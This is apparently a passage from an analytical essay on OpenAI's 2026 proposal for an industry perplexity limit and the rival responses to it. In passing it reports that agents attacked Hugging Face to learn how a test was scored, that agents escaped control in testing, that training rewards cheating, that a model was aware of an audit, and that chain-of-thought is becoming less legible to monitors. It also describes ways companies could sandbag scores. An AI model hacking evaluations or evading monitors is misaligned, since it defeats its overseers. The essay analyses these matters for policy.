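| METR's report | 17 | Kahn gave it as a reason for the wider alarm | AI may soon bring fundamental advances in training (November) |
| California's lawsuit | 6 | Background in the December interview | The Hugging Face break-in (September) |
| Anthropic's stock market debut | 3 | A separate story in Kahn's column | None |
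| Riemann proof | 2 | Kahn called the essay partly a response to it | OpenAI's own mathematical results (November) |

One of the fuller summaries of the November essay, by 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, mentions none of the five.

The proposal doesn't look like a response to the elections, though there was plenty of time for one. In September, Pachocki had wanted "widely mandated safety bars". In November, after voters had elected a Congress more likely to mandate them, he asked companies to make commitments to each other. The elections could still have played a part, since companies sometimes offer voluntary rules to prevent a law.

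The White House Accord explains this change better. Most of the American companies that would have to observe a common limit had signed it, and Altman's endorsement of the essay, which Mowshowitz quotes, linked perplexity to the standards they had agreed to set. The accord also left them to police themselves, as Basu noted, which gave each of them a reason to propose how to do it.

Of the five, METR's report is the closest in subject to the call. According to 杨, Pachocki writes that AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms, as well as working on alignment and monitoring. METR had just found signs of something similar at Anthropic. But Pachocki did not need METR's report to know that AI was speeding up AI research, because OpenAI had published its own figures on this in September.

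The report could have influenced Pachocki's choice of perplexity as a measure. METR's estimate of the speed-up depended heavily on an assumption about how difficulty is spread across benchmark tasks. Perplexity has a fixed formula and needs no such assumption. Newsroom America reports that Pachocki has complained that standard benchmarks are open to interpretation. But this influence is only a guess, and OpenAI had been using perplexity internally since at least 2019.

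The lawsuit is less likely to have prompted the call than it first appears. California accused OpenAI of inadequate monitoring on 16 November, and six days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted in public that the main ways of checking a model's alignment would get worse. The state's lawyers can quote that prediction, so someone writing with the lawsuit in mind would probably have said less. The lawsuit and the essay look related because both follow from the same break-in. The suit may have made OpenAI keener on rules for the whole industry, but the break-in probably mattered much more. Pachocki had discussed it in September, ten weeks before the state sued, and he said in the December interview that the extensive monitoring OpenAI has set up since then will not be enough.

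The stock offering is the weakest explanation for the timing. If OpenAI had wanted to unsettle Anthropic's new investors, it would have done better to publish before Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November. By the time OpenAI published on the Sunday, the sale had closed and Anthropic had its money.

After the Riemann proof, OpenAI had two days to prepare the essay. That is enough time to write a short one, and certainly to finish one already begun, but the figures might have taken longer. OpenAI tracks perplexity routinely, so most of the scores may already have been available, but overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) notes that GPT-3.5's score comes from the company's "current main evaluation dataset". GPT-3.5 is about four years old, so someone had probably retested it on newer text. It is hard to believe that OpenAI ran the test, wrote the essay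 and agreed to publish the results in one weekend.

Pachocki's essay relies on OpenAI's own mathematical results, hundreds of which the company had released on 6 October. He could therefore already make his argument without Anthropic's proof, although it was a far more famous example. This weakens Kahn's explanation, even though mathematics is central to the essay. Publication on a Sunday doesn't suggest that he was rushing to respond to Friday's news either, since *An Alien Mind* also came out on a Sunday.

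### Signs of longer preparation

On 8 September, eleven weeks before his November column, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped the industry would slow down. The next day, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who no longer believed they could safely slow the race on their own and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. The concern Pachocki expressed in November was therefore already common among AI companies before any of the five events.

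Pachocki also presented the new essay as a continuation of that debate. In the opening, he writes of the urgency of "shared" safety measures and links the word "shared" to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to 杨, he also calls a base model "an alien mind", the title of his September essay. Pachocki was offering a measure of progress, which Amodei's proposal had lacked.

Pachocki writes that publishing the figures "took some consideration" because they show competitors where OpenAI stands. Stanciuc quotes him using the plural on X: "We decided to provide more transparency". He doesn't say how long the decision took, but OpenAI had kept these figures private for years, and a company doesn't usually give rivals such information without several senior people agreeing. Altman's quick endorsement suggests that he knew the essay was coming.

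The figures are the best evidence for longer preparation. If OpenAI had published the chart in January 2026, readers would have seen a line that had barely moved since GPT-4, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Many would have taken it as proof that pretraining had stalled, and nobody would have seen an urgent need to limit the score. The steep improvement came during 2026, and the mathematical results that give it meaning came in the autumn. Raschka titled his post on the essay *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* and welcomed the chart as information from a closed lab that finally supported this claim.

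By 6 October, Pachocki had almost everything he needed for the essay: his own warning, Amodei's request for limits, a forum for setting standards, a steeply falling score and a large set of mathematical results. He published it nearly seven weeks later. He may have spent that time persuading colleagues to release the figures, or been busy running research at OpenAI. Either way, he could have developed the proposal well before the Riemann proof.

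### The release of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI had released its new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by Tuesday 17 November, five days before the essay. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote about the model on his weblog that day. The chart that Raschka reproduces covers models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, as well as an unreleased internal model. OpenAI could hardly publish a score under the Astra name before announcing the model, so it would have been difficult to publish this version of the chart much earlier than 17 November.

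This changes how much we can infer from the other dates. If the elections or METR's report prompted Pachocki to write, the wait for the new model could explain why he took more than two weeks to publish. The model's release could also explain why the essay appeared so soon after the lawsuit, Anthropic's debut and the Riemann proof. All three happened in the week when OpenAI could first show its latest score, so the essay would have come close to them even if Pachocki had ignored them.

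OpenAI could have published in October, before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, by including the model without naming it, as it did with another unreleased model. Still, a company planning to publish a history of its models has a good reason to wait a few weeks for the newest one.

The release also suggests a more cynical explanation. Willison found the early reaction mixed. The model scored slightly lower than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks, and some users found how it communicated confusing. A company that trails on benchmarks has an incentive to argue that they are a poor measure and to tell people it has something better in the lab. Faisal reports that *MIT Technology Review* also warned that AI companies' claims that their technology is dangerously powerful can also serve as marketing.

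The essay would be an odd piece of marketing, though OpenAI may well have welcomed the attention. The scores come from OpenAI's private code, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic, and publishing them gives Anthropic useful information. Pachocki also used them to argue for a limit that would one day stop OpenAI from training a better model. If he mainly wanted to make up for a lukewarm launch, he could have published the chart without calling for a limit.

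### Pachocki's explanation of his motives

*MIT Technology Review* published its interview with Pachocki, who rarely gives interviews, on Monday 7 December, two weeks after the essay. He said he was most concerned that "we will enter an arms race on AI", according to Faisal, and that unchecked development could produce systems generally smarter than people that people cannot really control. His answer was "to not train things that we cannot control". Newsroom America reports that he also feared AI improving itself could lead to a machine species that humans cannot compete with.

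He wanted the field to "seriously grapple with the possibility" of breakthroughs "over the next months", especially in pretraining. This explains his urgency better than any of the five events does. A company can't stop at a limit its model has already passed, so the industry has to agree on one before the next breakthrough. If he expects that breakthrough within months, he has good reason to speak up as soon as he has figures to show, regardless of other news.

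According to Faisal, Pachocki thinks AI's rapid progress in mathematics during 2026 hints at how much deep learning, the technology behind today's models, could gain from recursive self-improvement. That progress includes both the Riemann proof and OpenAI's own results. Neither Faisal nor Newsroom America reports that he gave the proof, the elections or Anthropic's stock offering as a reason for the essay.

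This is only weak evidence against Kahn's account. Pachocki gave the interview afterwards, and people tend to explain a decision by their principles more than by something they had just read. It would also be awkward for OpenAI's chief scientist to say that a rival's success had prompted him to publish.

### The proposal and its publication date

Kahn may be right about the date even if the proof did not prompt the proposal. If Alpöge had released his proof in December instead, Pachocki would still have had the September argument, the falling scores, OpenAI's mathematical results and his expectation of breakthroughs in the coming months. He would very probably still have proposed common limits quite soon, because a long delay would have made agreement before the next generation of models much harder. It is less clear that he would have chosen 22 November. With GPT-6.2 Astra released, he could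 publish whenever he liked, and news that alarmed so many of his readers on the Friday would have been a good reason to publish on the Sunday.

If the proof had still come out on 20 November but OpenAI's pretraining had not improved since GPT-4, Pachocki might have been just as alarmed by Anthropic's result, and he could have repeated his September call for a slowdown. But he would have had no falling perplexity curve to publish, and little reason to propose perplexity as the measure of how close the danger was.

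## How researchers and rival companies received the call

Readers welcomed the figures in Pachocki's essay more warmly than the limit he wanted to base on them. Altman, who as OpenAI's chief executive was not a neutral judge, praised both and said that agreeing on common limits would be "very wise". Among outsiders, Ajeya Cotra of METR came closest to endorsing a limit. Mowshowitz quotes her as glad that OpenAI had published the scores and hoping other companies would do the same. She called perplexity a natural metric to "create limits around". A colleague of hers who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thanked OpenAI for the data but was unsure that perplexity was the right measure for pacing. Tenobrus thought it much better than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Mowshowitz thought perplexity was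 a good candidate for one of several measures, but said it was missing "at least half the picture".

OpenAI would have earned some praise for these figures in any month, but the welcome was probably warmer because Anthropic had just annoyed the same readers. METR had published a report on Anthropic 17 days before the essay, and Anthropic had redacted evidence from it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thanked OpenAI for the information and added, "More than Anthropic did!", presumably referring to those redactions. Kahn wrote two days after the essay that the AI safety community had "increasingly fallen out of love with Anthropic" and saw it as reckless and hubristic.

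Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, strongly suspected that the unredacted version of METR's report contained the equivalent scores for Anthropic's models. He said he had no private information and was guessing on the basis that perplexity is an obvious thing to look at when studying how fast a company is improving its models. The guess is plausible, because the redactions METR disclosed were meant to protect information useful to rivals, and a company might well consider its pretraining scores useful to them. If Calvin is right, Anthropic withheld the figures on 5 November and then published them itself a month later, after OpenAI had published its own.

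Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and every other leading developer to publish their scores. He wrote on 30 November that if Anthropic thought perplexity was a poor measure, it should explain why. Four days later, Anthropic published its scores and explained why it thought the measure was poor.

### How token counts change the score

Davidmanheim raised the first detailed objection on the day the essay was published, pointing out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their log-perplexity because the score is averaged per token.

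Suppose two companies' models predict the same piece of code equally well, so that the negative log-probabilities of its tokens add up to 760 for both. The first company divides the code into 1,000 tokens and reports a log-perplexity of 760/1,000, or 0.76. The second divides it into 1,300 tokens and reports 760/1,300, or about 0.58. Under a common limit of 0.70, the first company could continue and the second would have broken the agreement, although neither model is better. Davidmanheim thought a naive comparison would put Anthropic in the second company's position.

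He acknowledged that Pachocki's wording allowed for an adjustment. The three OpenAI employees who answered the critics said the adjustment was not hard, and they are right about the arithmetic. The companies could divide the total by the number of bytes in the text, because the byte count doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. If the code takes up 4,000 bytes, both models score 0.19 per byte. The companies could also convert the limit. A log-perplexity of 0.70 over 1,000 tokens is a total of 700, so the second company's limit would be 700/1,300, or about 0.54.

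Davidmanheim's remaining complaint was that someone who wants a common rule in good faith should not leave it to others to explain why it needs adjusting. This seems a little harsh, since Pachocki himself said in the essay that scores from different companies are hard to compare.

Counting bytes does not make scores comparable if the companies test on different text. The Rupture Brief complained that every curve that could trigger the limit comes from a company's own code, and that neither Pachocki's essay nor the later one by Altman and Brockman names an outside verifier. Mowshowitz was less worried, because he cares most, at first, about how each company's scores change over time. Tracking those changes is enough to notice an acceleration, but setting the same limit for every company requires comparable scores. Without them, each company could promise to stay within a certain percentage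 of its own current score, but whichever company was ahead would stay ahead.

### The scores Anthropic published

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining scores on 4 December. He called Pachocki's article "a valuable contribution" and said he was responding in kind. The values below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his post. It dates the release of Fable 5.2 to September, but Anthropic announced the model on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The last column gives the AECI, the capability index METR used in its assessment.

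| Model | Date | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 | – |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 | 130, 132.9, 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
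| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. A direct comparison of these scores with OpenAI's would put Claude 1, from early 2023, already far past the window from 0.68 to 0.70 where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. Differences in how the companies split text into tokens are unlikely to account for the whole gap. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.761 is more than three times Fable 5.2's, so if the two models were equally good on the same text, Anthropic would have to be dividing it into more than three times as many tokens.

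Anthropic's November model, the most capable one it uses internally, scored 6.9 points higher on the AECI than the publicly available Fable 5.2. That gap is roughly three months of progress at the recent rate of about 29 points a year. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, three points below Fable 5.2, but Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models only in their public ones.

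OpenAI, too, has an unreleased model, with a log-perplexity of 0.732, nearly halfway from GPT-6.2 Astra to the top of Pachocki's window. OpenAI would cover the remaining distance in about two and a half months at its 2026 rate, or about ten months at its average rate since GPT-4. Companies that want to agree on testing rules before anyone uses a model in that window therefore have less time than an estimate based on released models would give.

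### What a pretraining score leaves out

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, asked Davidmanheim in a reply whether OpenAI meant to allow all post-training. Davidmanheim agreed that a rule covering only pretraining would be "fundamentally insufficient". Kaplan illustrated the problem with two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a log-perplexity of 0.876 and scored 137 on the AECI, while the reasoning model o3 had a worse log-perplexity, 0.902, but scored 149. A rule barring models with a log-perplexity below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

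According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a pretraining score, which reflects how well a model predicts text, shows the least a model is likely to be capable of, but not the most. A model that predicts text less well may have become just as capable through reinforcement learning. There is a milder version of this effect in Anthropic's recent models. Anthropic's unreleased August model predicts text better than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower on the AECI.

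Cotra and Denain had calculated that OpenAI's log-perplexity began falling about seven times faster in early 2026, but METR found no acceleration of that size in capability indexes. On 5 December METR offered a possible explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how much they gain from using more output tokens before they finish. This would fit OpenAI's history, because its reasoning models became much more capable by writing longer chains of thought while their pretraining scores hardly moved. Capability was therefore already rising quickly before log-perplexity began to fall. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis and has reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research.

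Pachocki's proposal allows for a second limit, on the finished model's capability, which would have caught o3. But until he says which other measurements he wants, it is reasonable to point out what would go wrong without them.

Kaplan also thinks that limiting only pretraining could make AI more dangerous. A company that can't pretrain a stronger model will probably take a smaller, cheaper one and train it much harder with reinforcement learning. It could even move next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not apply. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards. If one of them accidentally rewards cheating, more intense training makes the model better at cheating and more likely to do it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments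 contributed to some recent incidents. The break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked mainly to find out how a test was scored, makes the danger plausible.

Kaplan's evidence that stronger pretraining is safer comes from four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. In an automated audit in which lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19. The larger models did better, with Sonnet 5.5 scoring 3.10, Opus 5.5 scoring 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scoring 2.67. Kaplan's explanation is that a model with a better grasp of the world generalises better from its alignment training. He calls the evidence preliminary and admits that Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test. This is a serious problem because a model that recognises the audit may behave well only while it lasts. The evidence would be thin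 even without this problem, because it covers only four models from one company.

OpenAI fears the opposite, because better pretraining leaves monitors less written reasoning to read. Kaplan accepts that this is happening. He notes that OpenAI reported some loss of legibility in GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, and that Anthropic's own Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. He replies that the monitoring models are getting stronger too. That helps when there is written reasoning to check, but a stronger monitor still can't read reasoning that a model never wrote down, and would have to judge the model by its actions.

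The two chief scientists disagree about which stage of training is more dangerous to leave unlimited. Pachocki worries more about what stronger pretraining hides, while Kaplan worries more about what models learn from heavier reinforcement learning. Neither has enough evidence to settle the question. The obvious response is to limit the finished model's capability as well as its pretraining score, which would remove most of the incentive Kaplan describes.

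### Deliberately bad scores

Stein-Perlman thought a company could easily worsen its model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities the company cares about. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to manipulate it. Davidmanheim replied that perplexity was harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, though he agreed that a company could easily sabotage its score on a particular set of text.

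Pachocki prefers perplexity partly because companies can game benchmarks. He is right that perplexity is harder to game in ordinary competition, where every company wants to look strong, because it is hard to get a low log-perplexity on unseen text without predicting the text well. But a company approaching a limit wants to look weak, and it could make its model predict text badly in many ways.

Kaplan describes several of these, according to 机器之心. Towards the end of pretraining, developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model, which improves its score. A company could change this schedule, report a worse score and recover the lost ability in post-training. It could also add other training goals alongside next-token prediction, or leave the test text in a format that doesn't match what the model saw in training. If the limit were 0.70, such a trick might worsen a model's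 score from 0.69 to 0.71. The company would lose almost nothing, since neither its customers nor its staff care about a base model's score.

By contrast, a company that wanted a worse score on a capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and Kaplan thinks auditors would detect the lie more easily. This argument is strong when applied to released models, but weaker for models that a company uses only internally, because there are no customers to disappoint. Internal models also matter most for recursive self-improvement.

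Both measures therefore need an outsider to run the tests. An evaluator embedded in the company could choose the text and its format, and could ask why the training schedule changed just before the model reached the limit. The Rupture Brief notes that Kaplan's post includes embedded evaluators and independent testers, and suggests that scrutiny from regulators might also deter manipulation.

### Doubts about the steep fall

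Some of the alarm about Pachocki's essay came from the steep fall in OpenAI's curve. Toby Ord suspects the fall is an artefact of the test. gw accepts the data but attributes the fall to a two-year backlog of ordinary human research. The five or six months between the Spud model and GPT-6.2 Astra would be enough time to apply that research, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. gw called this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat" and thought METR should have discussed it.

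Anthropic's figures provide a check that neither critic had in November. Among Anthropic's released models, the curve steepened only slightly in 2026, although 机器之心 describes it as clearly steeper. Log-perplexity fell by about 7 per cent a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and at an annual rate of about 9 per cent over the next seven months, until Fable 5.2 came out in November. OpenAI's rate of decline rose from roughly 2 per cent a year to nearly 20. Anthropic's curve bends noticeably only if one adds the unreleased models, and this exaggerates the bend because the company had those models well before it could have released them.

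If AI had suddenly transformed pretraining everywhere, Anthropic's curve should show it too, particularly since METR thinks AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. gw's explanation predicts a steep fall at OpenAI alone. But a faulty test at OpenAI would likely produce the same pattern, so Anthropic's figures do not resolve Ord's concern. OpenAI could resolve it by testing the same models again on a larger and more varied set of text.

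Anthropic's steadier curve is not very reassuring, however. METR judged that the company had roughly doubled the pace at which it improves its models, evidently without a sharp fall in pretraining loss, so anyone watching only perplexity could have missed the change.

### Limiting the research instead of the model

Stein-Perlman thinks forbidding companies to create models above a certain capability is "a fundamentally bad way to do pacing", however capability is measured. His main reason is that researchers would keep finding better training methods while they waited. Suppose better methods double what a company can get from the same chips every six months, and the limit holds for two years. When it ends, the company can immediately train a model as if it had 16 times as many chips. Much of the postponed progress would then arrive in one step. He also expects that the pause would probably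 end suddenly if China stole the accumulated methods. Lorica notes that Kaplan shares the first concern.

Stein-Perlman would prefer to cap computing power. Five days before Pachocki wrote, Westover and Sheffield (2026) had published a detailed version of this idea in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They would limit the computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable, but let it use the rest for safety research or for serving outside users. The company would then develop new methods more slowly because it would have less computing power to test them.

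It is hard to decide which work counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that companies can't evade by relabelling their work and that reasonable experts can apply without much argument. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would also slow safety research, so they exclude some kinds of work. They accept that their definition will sometimes include harmless work, because they consider it worse to miss real capability research. They do not expect a perfect boundary, since safety work such as better monitoring could also give a company a better way to score its models during reinforcement learning.

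A cap on a company's total research computing is very different from a cap on a single training run. On the day Kaplan published his post, his colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some of its most advanced, with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each, in many cases far fewer. 机器之心 points out that two state AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 10^26 operations as the threshold for their strictest duties. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10^25. Kaplan thinks a company could stay among the leaders without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, because methods have improved so quickly.

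This weakens the case for limiting the size of training runs, but it hardly affects Stein-Perlman's argument. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since companies need a lot of it for experiments, reinforcement learning and producing training data. A cap on total computing power would cover all of these uses.

Stein-Perlman's second choice is a delay before deployment. Amodei has proposed a similar delay for use inside companies. After finishing a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. If a company needs 120 days to build each new generation, a 30-day wait cuts the number of generations per year from about three to about two and a half. If AI has cut the building time to 30 days, the same wait halves the number from twelve to six. A fixed delay therefore has little effect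 at first and a larger one as research speeds up, without anyone having to measure the acceleration.

The main advantage of Pachocki's ceiling is that it ends only when someone has met the safety milestone. A 30-day delay ends after 30 days even if the evaluators have found something alarming and need another month. Stein-Perlman replies that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If so, a company would either keep its promise and wait at the ceiling for a very long time, or grow impatient and settle for weak evidence. This is a better objection to common limits than any about tokens, because replacing perplexity with another measure would not answer it.

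Davidmanheim would go further than any of them and stop all training until there are agreed rules. He thinks this is the right first step because the risk is high and nobody is certain how to measure it. A halt would give companies a reason to agree quickly, but it would itself require an agreement they do not yet have.

### Anthropic's counterproposal

Amodei welcomed OpenAI's disclosure as a step towards a standard measure of capabilities, according to Newsroom America. On 30 November he published the sequel to *We Must Pace the Frontier* and announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, 机器之心 reports. The company would use the time to do alignment research and to protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Altman and Brockman described OpenAI's September pause the same day, so eight days after Pachocki's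 essay both companies had announced slowdowns without waiting for an agreement.

If METR is right about the doubling, Anthropic could make up the six-week delay with progress that would have taken it twelve weeks at its old pace. Delaying only pretraining also leaves reinforcement learning unrestricted, which is Kaplan's objection to a pretraining limit. A single short delay gives a company much less reason to change its methods than a lasting limit would, but the inconsistency is still a little awkward.

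Kaplan wrote that developers "must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", so he and Pachocki agree about the purpose. He would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add other measures:

- a score for the finished model's capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index
- tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people are still involved

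He wants embedded evaluators to check the results, including for models that outsiders cannot otherwise access. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to having such evaluators. He also thinks the measures would work well with Amodei's waiting period.

This partly answers Mowshowitz, who had complained that Anthropic preferred to evaluate capabilities but had "failed to even name a concrete alternative metric". Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how a company allocates its computing power. Yet Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divided computing power between capability and safety. These three metrics don't measure how capable a model is, so they could supplement a ceiling but not define one.

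The capability index has its own weaknesses. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended heavily on how it spaced the points on the scale. The spacing would matter greatly for a limit on points gained per year, but much less for a ceiling, which only requires agreement on whether a model is above or below it. A company can also calculate the score only after building the model, whereas it can measure perplexity during pretraining. The two measures roughly offset each other's weaknesses, which is a good reason to use both.

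Because Kaplan's scheme uses several measures, it is harder to cheat than a limit on perplexity alone. It is also harder to negotiate, and Pachocki wants an agreement before the next breakthrough. If a model exceeds the limit on one measure but stays below it on three others, the company will want to continue and its critics will want it to stop. The rules would have to state in advance whether one breach is enough to require a stop.

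Some outside commentators agreed with Kaplan that one number is not enough. Elvis Saravia, a co-founder of the AI education company DAIR.AI, was pleased that Anthropic had followed OpenAI in publishing its scores, but warned that the scores don't capture the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning. Lorica thinks that the share of development work done by AI, and progress in monitoring it, deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

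### Other companies and governments

On 7 December, 15 days after the essay, Faisal wrote that no lab had agreed to a limit and that nobody had set a threshold. He and Newsroom America report a response from only one rival, Anthropic. They mention no reply to Pachocki's proposal from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, any Chinese developer or the US government, though some of them may have commented elsewhere.

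Google's answer matters a great deal because Google can train models nearly as good as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If those two stopped at a ceiling and Google did not, they would be in the same position as company A when it pauses alone. Meta and xAI could also use the time to catch up. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House Accord, so they already have regular meetings where they could discuss a limit, but the accord does not require them to accept one.

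Some evidence suggests that Google will hold back when the danger is specific enough. Newsroom America, relaying other outlets' stories, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused research on using AI for cryptography while the National Security Agency considers restrictions. Pausing work in one narrow field is a much smaller sacrifice than accepting a general ceiling, and a government agency was already involved. Still, the pause shows that three rivals can stop the same kind of work at about the same time.

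The Rupture Brief observed that government has so far appeared only as a plaintiff, in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. This slightly understates the role of the White House, which brought the companies together in September, but no government has offered to verify or enforce a common limit. Chinese participation would probably be even harder to arrange, because Trump has refused to work with China on AI safety.

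### Suspicions about OpenAI's motives

Few critics accused OpenAI of acting in bad faith. *MIT Technology Review* pointed out that such warnings can also serve as marketing, but this applies to almost any AI company, and Faisal cites no evidence that marketing prompted OpenAI's warning.

Davidmanheim noticed that accounts on X sympathetic to OpenAI "rallied around this very quickly, and strongly", and were defending the proposal at length. OpenAI may have prepared its supporters, but it is equally possible that people who work there liked the idea and had seen the essay before publication, which is normal for an essay by the chief scientist. His point about tokens could also suggest that OpenAI was trying to handicap Anthropic, but he did not claim this, and OpenAI employees immediately accepted that the scores would need adjusting.

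Neither suspicion involves the lawsuit or Anthropic's rise. One Rupture Brief article describes both Pachocki's proposal and California's lawsuit, including the allegation that OpenAI lost control of agents at least 80 times in testing, but it does not suggest that one led to the other. Kahn describes the anger at Anthropic but does not suggest that OpenAI set out to exploit it.

OpenAI benefited from the comparison with Anthropic, as Kokotajlo's thanks show, and someone at OpenAI may have foreseen this. But Anthropic could easily remove that advantage, and 12 days later it published its own curve, along with capability scores for three models it had not released.
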